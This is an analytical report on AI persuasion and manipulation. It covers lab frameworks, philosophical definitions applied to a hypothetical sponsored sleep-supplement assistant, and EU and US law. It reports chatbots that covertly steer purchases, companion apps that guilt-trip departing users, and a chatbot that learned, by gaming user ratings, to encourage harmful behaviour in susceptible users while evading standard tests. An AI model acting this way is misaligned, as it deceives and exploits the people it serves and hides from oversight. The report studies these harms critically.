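OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required testing models before release for four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just above the threshold from "low".

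OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 dropped the persuasion category. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The change removed a test that could have blocked a release, though it was not a decision to permit manipulation.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. An assistant that persuaded a million people to buy a slightly worse product would fall far below this threshold.

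Usage policies apply to smaller harms. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or conduct political campaigns. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but still prohibits deceptive political uses and voter targeting. These policies mainly restrict customers, but in the sleep case the operator itself would profit from the pitch.

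OpenAI, which has its own advertising business, has promised to keep answers independent of ads, not to optimise for time spent, and not to run political ads for now. In March 2026 it reported that the ads had not affected consumer trust, according to its own measures. The promises are voluntary, so the company can revise them, although legal duties may limit what it does.

### Which claims have evidence

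Kopp describes all these practices as parts of one system with six layers. Companies collect data, build profiles, decide whom to target, generate the ads, interact with people through chatbots and feeds, and measure the results, which feed back into data collection. Much of this is visible in products that companies advertise to marketers, but Kopp infers what the combined system learns about each person. The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal.

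| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use what people write in chats to choose ads | Documented | Statements by OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta |
| Memory and reactions to earlier ads affect which ads a person sees | Documented for ChatGPT, with personalisation on | OpenAI's help page |
| Companion apps put emotional pressure on people who try to leave | Documented for five apps | The audit by De Freitas and colleagues |
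| A Sponsored Agent fits its pitch to what a customer has just told it | Plausible from the design | The user explains what matters, and the agent replies for a business |
| Advertisers' payments change the ordinary answers of a major assistant | No public evidence | OpenAI and Anthropic rule it out for their assistants |
| A deployed assistant learns which persuasive tactics work on one person and reuses them | No public evidence | Kopp asserts it, but known product features do not establish it |

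Kopp writes that memory systems "store what worked on a given user across sessions" and that chatbots choose among scarcity, social proof and emotional appeals according to the person's weaknesses. The practice Kopp describes combines three abilities. Any modern chatbot can adjust to a person's last reply, and many can remember facts from earlier conversations. The third ability is building a persuasion profile from the person's reactions, as Kaptein and van Halteren's reminder system did.

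ChatGPT's ad system similarly takes account of which finished ads a person hides or clicks. That is different from an assistant learning that reassurance works better on the woman than a discount does. A memory entry about her fear of becoming dependent on sleeping pills could help a sponsor, but it doesn't record a successful pitch. Kopp also argues that Meta's and Google's ad tools in effect assess how susceptible people are to persuasion, but predicting who will buy is different from estimating how easily someone can be persuaded.

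The lack of public evidence that companies' chatbots learn what influences individual users is only mildly reassuring, because the records that would reveal it are on the operators' servers. Operators might not know about it either, since standard tests missed the selective behaviour that Williams and colleagues found in their chatbot.

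## When does tailored influence become manipulation?

OpenAI's usage policy forbids manipulating people, and Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. To apply either rule to the case of the woman who sleeps badly, someone has to decide which sales pitches count as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the same pitch can be manipulative under one account but not another.

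Three versions of the sleep case illustrate the differences. In all three, the supplement isn't habit-forming and helps some people a little, while a free course of sleep exercises helps most people more, and these facts are public. The operator has told the assistant to sell the supplement, and the woman doesn't know about the contract.

- **Accurate pitch:** the assistant could say several true things about the supplement. It says that the supplement isn't habit-forming, because she has mentioned her mother's dependence on sleeping pills.
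- **Timed pitch:** the assistant makes the same true statement, but waits until three in the morning, after she has written that she can't stop crying, because she is more likely to buy then.
- **False pitch:** the assistant says that the supplement worked as well as sleeping pills in clinical trials. No such trials exist.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

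This definition separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, because people who give reasons or make threats do so openly. Lying counts as manipulation because planting a false belief is a covert way to influence someone. Some nudges count too. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, while adding nutrition labels isn't.

The account works best for cases like the timed pitch. In an example by Susser and colleagues, a psychiatrist advertises to people who seem to have depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The ad could be true, and some of those people might benefit from treatment. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulative, because they think the harm lies in how the decision is made rather than in its result. They argue that even well-meant manipulation leaves people unable to understand their own behavior,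 as if a lifelong bad habit had vanished overnight for no apparent reason. They accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh this harm.

However, people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several examples. In one, a father gets his daughter to cancel a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. In another, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol, without hiding what he wants to happen. When a user says goodbye, some companion apps use guilt much as the father does, by implying that the companion will suffer.

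Susser and colleagues would say that people who use such tactics openly are attempting manipulation, but succeed only if the target doesn't notice what they are doing. Klenk objects that whether manipulation has occurred then depends on how alert the target is. This view also makes teaching the public to spot manipulation look like the remedy, when restraining the manipulators may be better.

In a shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to promote certain e-books and hide the promotion, and about 15 percent of its users reported bias. On a strict reading of the hidden-influence account, the chatbot could have manipulated only the other users, even though it had the same instructions for everyone. In an earlier shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, covert steering also changed the choices of people who noticed it.

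### Getting around a person's reason

Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal message is the classic example, because it never enters conscious thought. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Klenk quotes, offers a broader version in which an action is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw on a distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it by triggering emotions the person is aware of. The father's guilt trip is the second kind, so these accounts can handle manipulation that isn't hidden.

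These accounts have more trouble with lies. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons well, but from a false belief. These accounts can also be too broad. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a very trustworthy speaker bypasses deliberation too, because listeners take the speaker's word.

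An appeal to emotion does not always bypass reason either. The woman's fear of dependence is reasonable given what happened to her mother, and a pitch that addresses it gives her relevant information. But *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes drawing attention to something a person already fears and heightening that fear in its list of manipulative tactics. The assistant would be doing this if it told her one story after another about people addicted to sleeping pills.

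### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account concerns the attitude of the influencer. An action is manipulative if:

1. the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so.

Klenk calls this careless influence. Under the test, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the designers chose them simply because they get people to open the app, and would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate. The notifications are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why meditating is worthwhile.

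This account fits chatbots trained by reinforcement learning particularly well. If the reward is for making a sale, a chatbot scores as well by wearing a customer down as by giving a good reason. The company has then made the reward indifferent to how the chatbot persuades, whatever its staff intend.

But the definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A shop might find that an honest comparison of all its mattresses sells more than any other page, and publish it for that reason alone. The shop doesn't care whether the page reveals reasons, so the page is manipulative by Klenk's definition, even though it gives customers just what they need to choose well. Klenk accepts that many economic transactions and much of parenting count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but a second theory then has to explain which careless influence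 is wrongful.

Klenk also raises the possibility that machines can't aim to reveal reasons. In that case, even a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting would be manipulative, and the definition couldn't separate good chatbots from bad ones.

### What a person would choose with more information and time

Tarsney judges a statement only by its effect on the listener. The standard is what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has received all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think it over. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse.

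For example, suppose the woman thinks the supplement has a 30 percent chance of helping her, and would put it at 40 percent after reading all the evidence. A pitch that raises her estimate to 45 percent brings it closer to 40, but one that raises it to 60 percent takes it further away, so it is deceptive even if every word is true. Tarsney also compares what she does after the pitch with what she would have done without it. The pitch is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would consider worse on informed reflection.

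The definition works best for statements that are true but misleading. Tarsney gives the example of a car maker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People tolerate such tactics from other people because they expect them and can allow for them. Tarsney thinks AI calls for a stricter standard, since it can produce far more misleading truths and may become better at misleading people than people are at allowing for it.

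Tarsney's definition leaves out the process of influence, so it can miss some bad methods. Suppose the assistant frightens the woman with invented stories until she takes the free course, which she would have chosen on reflection. The stories may be deceptive, but this influence isn't manipulative under Tarsney's definition. Susser and colleagues would say it is. The definition can also count honest speech as manipulative, such as a doctor's clear and accurate explanation that tends to confuse patients into choosing badly.

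Tarsney's definition is also hard to apply to tailored messages in practice, because it depends on what a statement tends to do, and a message written for one person at one moment has no track record. Researchers would have to estimate its tendency from how similar people respond, as with persuadability. They could compare people's choices before a conversation, after it, and after careful study of the evidence. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

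### Rational persuasion and six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, combine several of these ideas. Rational persuasion changes people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. The two often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client.

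They also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Rational persuasion can end badly, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation involves harm in the process even when the outcome is good.

They describe their list of mechanisms by which AI persuades as incomplete, but it gives a good idea of what to look for in a transcript. The last column applies the list to the sleep case.

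| Mechanism | Examples from the list | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, claiming shared interests | Praise her for being so careful about what she takes |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | First-person pronouns, simulated feelings | Write that it has been worrying about her |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to views or mood | Bring up her mother |
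| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, misrepresented identity | Claim to be a sleep specialist |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, unsupported guarantees | Warn that another bad month will ruin her heart |
| Altering the choice environment | Anchoring, decoys, cherry-picking | Compare the supplement only with sleeping pills |

El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. Speaking to a listener's concerns is part of arguing well, and they don't count an argument as rational persuasion if the listener can't understand its language or jargon. The danger is that personalisation makes other mechanisms more effective. For example, an anxious person may be easier to frighten. So whether the assistant manipulates the woman by mentioning her mother depends on what it does with the information.

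### How the accounts judge the three pitches

| Account | Accurate pitch | Timed pitch | False pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Depends on whether hiding the contract makes it covert | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation | Manipulation if her distress, not the fact, persuades her | Not manipulation on a strict reading |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on why the system chose it | Manipulation | Manipulation |
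| Informed reflection (Tarsney) | Depends on what she would have done otherwise | Same test; the hour matters only if it changes what she does | Deceptive; manipulation if she would regard the purchase as a worse choice |
| Rational persuasion or manipulation (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Rational persuasion, unless leaving out the free course is cherry-picking | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |

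The accurate pitch is the hardest case and the one a careful company would be most likely to use. Susser and colleagues don't object to informational ads aimed at people looking for such a product, but they call ads that look like ordinary content a kind of Trojan horse. A pitch inside an answer she asked for resembles those ads. On Klenk's account, the pitch is manipulative if the system would have said anything that sold the bottle and what it said was relevant only by chance, which is likely if the system was instructed to sell.

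On Tarsney's account, the pitch is manipulative if the woman would otherwise have found the free course, because it led her away from an option she would have preferred. The same pitch is not manipulative if she would otherwise have done nothing and, on reflection, would prefer a mild supplement to nothing.

Disclosing the contract would mostly answer the objection that the influence is hidden. It wouldn't change why the system chose its words, though it might prompt her to look for alternatives.

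Existing experiments provide some of the evidence needed to apply these accounts. Salvi and colleagues measured whether people noticed the steering and what they chose, but not which book they would have wanted after careful study. Sabour and colleagues came closer to Tarsney's test, because some of the options they offered were clearly worse for the person. Neither study could show whether a commercial operator cares about giving its customers good reasons, which would require evidence of the operator's instructions and training goals.

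### What adaptive influence could do to epistemic agency

All these accounts can be used to judge a single pitch. A broader worry is how people's beliefs change as an assistant answers more of their questions. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses this in terms of epistemic agency, the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. He also draws on Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch (2021), who add that people have a responsibility to update their beliefs when new evidence arrives and to respect others enough to learn from them. They argue that the internet has expanded epistemic agency by making information widely available, but has made it harder to exercise responsibly, partly because of personalisation and partly because it is difficult to judge whom to trust.

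Coeckelbergh's main example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and wants to give up her belief that white people are superior. AI can make that belief easier to keep than to revise, though she remains free to change it. Propagandists can use AI to target her, and her social media feed may leave out opposing views. AI may also make statistics linking skin colour to success easier to find than explanations of what causes the link.

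Coeckelbergh writes mostly about social media. Combined with Tarsney's points about misleading truths, his concern leads to an argument that would apply to a chatbot even if it never said anything false:

1. People control their beliefs only as far as they can find and weigh the relevant evidence.
2. An adaptive system with a sponsor's goal selects, from many true statements, the ones most likely to move a particular person towards that goal.
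3. True statements selected in this way can lead the person to a belief that the evidence as a whole does not support.
4. When a message is public, competitors, journalists and friends can point out what it omits. Hardly anyone else sees a private conversation.
5. The person could look for the missing evidence, but someone who relies on one assistant for most information is less likely to do so.
6. Such a system can therefore shape people's beliefs in ways they are unlikely to correct, which reduces their control over those beliefs.

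To illustrate premise 3, suppose there are five facts in favour of the supplement and five against. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that it is worth buying, and each unfavourable one halves them. If the woman starts at even odds and hears all ten, she stays at 50 percent. If she hears only three of the favourable facts, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

But this assumes she treats the three facts as a fair sample. If she knows a seller picked them, they should hardly change her mind, because a seller with five good points can always produce three. So the argument depends heavily on whether she knows, or could find out, that someone is selecting the evidence for a purpose.

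### Testing the argument

**Teachers and doctors tailor too.** A good teacher picks the example that will get through to a particular pupil, and a good doctor explains a risk differently to an anxious patient than to a calm one. They also choose among many true statements, usually in private. The doctor is supposed to serve the patient's goals, whereas the assistant in the sleep case serves a company's. That difference matters, but it is a conflict of interest, not a problem with tailoring itself. A doctor who secretly earned a commission on each bottle would be doing the same wrong without any AI.

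**Dialogue with AI can correct false beliefs.** In the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy believers became less convinced after GPT-4 Turbo responded to the reasons they gave for their beliefs. A similar chatbot could help Claire find evidence against the belief she wants to give up. Because adaptive dialogue can increase epistemic agency as well as reduce it, the argument can't be a general objection to adaptation. Using AI to correct beliefs raises the question of who decides which ones need correcting. Tarsney opposes letting AI mislead people for their own good, because this would in effect promote the beliefs and values of developers or regulators. A chatbot that offers accurate facts people can check largely avoids that problem.

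**People often rely on sources they haven't checked.** Coeckelbergh doesn't expect people to question everything they believe. Relying on a source is reasonable if it is reliable and people would find out if it weren't. A train timetable passes this test because a mistake strands many passengers, who then complain. A tailored pitch doesn't, because other people never received it and can't compare it with their own experience. Tarsney writes that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily lead him past particular billboards or restaurants.

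A defender of the argument can therefore reply that what matters is whether the person can detect and contest the influence. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that influence built into suggestions and ordinary conversation is harder to spot than manipulative screen design. Theirs is a position paper, but the low detection rate in the e-book experiment is consistent with their claim. Detection is still possible, because the woman can ask a pharmacist or a rival chatbot. She may also have a written record of everything the assistant told her, which most customers of a pushy salesperson don't have.

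Defenders can also argue that scale matters, because one line in a system prompt can affect millions of people, far more than a dishonest adviser could mislead. Tarsney adds that humans have roughly similar abilities, which limits how far they can exploit one another with subtle tricks, and that this may not hold between humans and future AI. Scale increases the total harm, but it doesn't change the kind of wrong each customer suffers. It may even make rules easier to enforce, since an inspector can read one system prompt more easily than monitor thousands of salespeople.

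Two objections remain, and the first is empirical. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The persuasion experiments described so far measured changes in opinions and choices, not whether people became less able to revise their beliefs. Klenk also concedes, in Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), that the effect of personalised targeting is contested and, if anything, small. That fits the small gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

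Google DeepMind's memory trial provides a little evidence for premise 5. Some people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, including those whose chatbot wasn't personalised, so tailoring alone can't explain the drop. The drop may have more to do with talking to a chatbot every day.

The other objection is that the argument doesn't identify a wrong specific to AI. Passing off a sales pitch as advice is an old wrong, though AI makes it cheaper and harder for outsiders to see. Premise 4 is the most plausible candidate for a new wrong, because the harm extends beyond the person in the conversation. If a campaign gives every voter a different set of true facts, its opponents don't know which case they have to answer. Door-to-door canvassers have always been able to do this to some extent, but with far less information about each voter and on a far smaller scale.

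### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In the sleep case, the intention comes from the sponsor, who wants sales, and the operator, who writes the instruction. The assistant is their tool, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself intends anything.

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user ratings is a harder case. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent of users who would reward this, though nobody told it to. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the chatbot manipulated those users only if it did so intentionally. The traditional definition of deception raises the same difficulty, because it requires the deceiver to intend to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false.

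Some philosophers respond by using concepts that a language model might satisfy. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, counts a system as capable of deception only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that can do this may then differ in five respects, including skill, inclination to deceive and awareness of their situation. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, similarly looks for a generalised version of mental states such as belief. Tarsney also discusses a definition by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. He objects that a system might push people consistently in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent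 set of incentives.

Tarsney's own definition avoids the issue by leaving intention out. If a system can persuade shoppers to buy a harmful product, it is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it. He accepts that a system's intentions might still help predict its behavior, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of situations.

Which definition is better depends on what it is used for. Whether a model deserves blame may well depend on whether it has something like intentions. A company deciding whether to release the model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, mainly needs to know its effects.

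Even if the model isn't to blame, people can be, because responsibility doesn't always require intent. A manufacturer that sells an untested heater is at fault if the heater catches fire, even though nobody intended it. In the sleep case, the sponsor chooses the goal. The operator decides whether to accept that goal, writes the system prompt, has the logs needed to find out what happened, and may also control the training rewards. A developer that only supplied the model usually knows less about how others use it, but controls how readily the model follows an instruction to deceive.

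The woman has the least control over the pitch. Coeckelbergh doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs that others shaped in ways beyond their control. Klenk's objection to the hidden-influence account also applies here, because it would be unfair to make her responsible for catching the operator.

The hardest case is an operator that tested its chatbot and found nothing wrong. Standard tests missed the problem in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, so such an operator could once have said it had no way of knowing. That excuse has been weaker since they published their results in 2024. An operator that trains on user ratings now has good reason to check how its chatbot treats the users who are easiest to influence.

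## What do existing laws cover, and what do they miss?

Whether the assistant in the sleep case breaks the law depends on where the woman lives, not on which philosophical account of manipulation is right, because each statute defines the influence it forbids. Suppose first that she lives in Germany, where European Union law applies, and then that she lives in California. The operator still has a secret contract to sell her the supplement. The assistant might make an accurate pitch, time its pitch for three in the morning when she is crying, or make false claims about clinical trials.

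### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by a German regulator. It covers a practice only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
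3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts, cite the size of these fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

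The false pitch is plainly a deceptive technique. The timed pitch resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a company secretly infers people's emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Another example is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. The accurate pitch is harder to classify. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, and this assistant is not open about its own. But it would be odd to call a true and relevant statement a manipulative technique.

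The ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it, so it avoids Klenk's objection that manipulation should not depend on how alert the target is. It also covers unintended manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, which is roughly what happened when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings. A provider can still escape the ban if the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate precautions.

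A minor influence does not count as distortion. Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If the messages are too personalised for an average to be informative, the Commission lets authorities consider the effect on a particular individual. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the instruction to persuade led many people to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It is less clear that it appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

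The sleep case most likely falls outside the ban because the ban requires **significant harm**. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers its severity, cumulative effects, duration and the number of people affected. But the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. If a bottle costs €20 a month, the woman loses €240 a year. A million customers like her would lose €240 million a year, and each person's loss could still fall below the threshold. The harm would count as significant if the pitch led her to stop treatment for a serious illness or to spend her savings.

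Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it does require material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. These categories do not cover a month of bad sleep. The Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under the first ban, which is relevant to companion apps that pressure users who say goodbye. If the woman had a lasting mental illness, it might count as a disability. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

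### The duty to disclose the machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An amendment made shortly before that date postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that the transparency duties took effect on time. The amendment also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but they concern AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

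The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out what counts as telling people they are talking to an AI. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the product an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users seek health advice or may be in distress, and both apply to the woman.

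None of this tells her who is paying. The guidelines come closest in a passage on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases. The Commission wants agents to disclose the person on whose behalf they act. That would fit the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing, which already carry a label. Applying it to an ordinary assistant with a secret contract would require an ambitious reading of Article 50(1), which mentions only the fact that the system is AI.

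The rule on emotion recognition has a similar limit. Companies must tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them, but the Act covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The rule therefore applies if the assistant detects distress in the woman's voice, but not if it infers distress from the typed words "I can't stop crying".

### Other EU rules

Ordinary consumer law protects the woman better than the AI Act does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices by businesses towards consumers. A business misleads by omission if neither it nor the context makes its commercial intent clear, so the secret contract is a problem even if every sentence of the pitch is true. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement also counts against a business under the directive,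 and the timed pitch fits that description fairly well.

The directive has no threshold of significant harm. In a 2016 case about a Danish television company, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities need not prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The European Commission cites two other rulings that could matter for chatbots. In 2013 the court accepted that accurate information can mislead because of how a business presents it, and in 2024 it accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

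Data protection law governs the personal information used to make the pitch. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as sensitive, and in 2022 the Court of Justice extended this protection to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. In practice, the operator would need the woman's explicit consent to use her remarks about her sleep for marketing. Her mother's drug dependence is also health data, but her mother never used the assistant and so cannot have consented. The woman can object at any time to direct marketing, including profiling for it. The stricter rules on fully automated decisions probably do not help her, because they cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a sales pitch rarely has.

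The Digital Services Act restricts targeted advertising on online platforms, but its rules may not cover private conversations with an AI assistant. It bars platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, and from showing minors ads based on profiling. Platforms must also label ads and name who paid for them. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information users provide and spreads it to the public. An assistant that talks with each user privately does not obviously do that, so a company could face these rules for its social network but not for its chatbot.

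A separate regulation on political persuasion has applied in full since October 2025. It allows online political ads to be targeted only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. If a campaign paid an operator to insert arguments about basic income, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues, it would have to label them. It is less certain that the regulation would cover an operator that promoted its owner's opinions between elections, without payment or a campaign. The AI Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the duties for such systems have been postponed to December 2027.

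On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the substance of the directive and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. The obligations would cover, among other things, manipulative design, personalised pricing and AI agents that act for consumers. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. An early analysis, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), left open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved.

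### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The false pitch clearly qualifies, since the FTC expects supplement sellers to have scientific evidence for health claims. The secret contract probably qualifies too. In a 2015 statement on ads that resemble news or other content, the FTC said that hiding a message's commercial nature can be deceptive even if its product claims are true. In a 2023 blog post, an FTC staff member applied the same idea to chatbots, writing that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering an answer.

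Deception law also makes companies' own promises partly enforceable. OpenAI has told users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If ads began to influence them while OpenAI was still saying this, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC noted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The €240 million that falls below the AI Act's threshold would therefore count as substantial injury, at least in principle. The operator would probably reply that the woman could have avoided the loss by asking a pharmacist.

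### State laws on bots and companions

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The operator can comply by disclosing that the assistant is a bot, and the law doesn't limit how hard the assistant can then sell.

Newer laws address companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person could mistake it for one, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to give extra protection to users they know are minors. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue. Both laws define companion chatbots by features such as a sustained personal relationship,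 so a general assistant may fall outside them. Kopp objects that SB 243 regulates specific interactions but not the underlying capabilities, including inferring emotions and optimising persuasion.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to covering the sleep case. It requires such a chatbot to label any advertisement and disclose the sponsorship, and it bars the operator from using what a person writes to decide which product to advertise or how to present it. Under the second rule, the assistant could not have used the woman's fear of dependence to sell to her, even if it had disclosed the contract. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so.

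### How far free speech limits regulation

The First Amendment limits what American legislators could add, but it protects commercial speech less than most other speech. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can freely ban misleading advertising. To restrict truthful advertising, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. Requiring a business to disclose plain facts is easier to justify, so a rule requiring an assistant to name its sponsor would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

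Restricting the tailoring itself would be harder. Vermont once barred drug companies from using doctors' individual prescribing records to market drugs to them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it restricted marketers but let others use the same data.

Two older US Supreme Court cases concern sales conversations. In 1978, the Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who had solicited young accident victims in person, one of them in hospital. It reasoned that an in-person pitch can press people for an immediate answer and leave them no time to compare or reflect. In 1993, it struck down Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants because the state had no real evidence of harm. A law on selling by chatbot would therefore need evidence of harm. The large effect of the sales instruction in the e-book experiment would help a legislature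 defend such a law. A ban on personalisation would be harder to defend, because the measured effect of personal data was small.

The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly. Restrictions based on its content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and false political statements are often lawful. The FTC regulates commerce, not opinions. If an American operator secretly instructed its assistant to argue against basic income, the operator might break no federal law unless it had advertised the assistant as neutral.

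Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech, but the ruling came at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and does not bind other courts.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional dependence and persuasion more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover algorithms that generate content. The rules forbid companies from building models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

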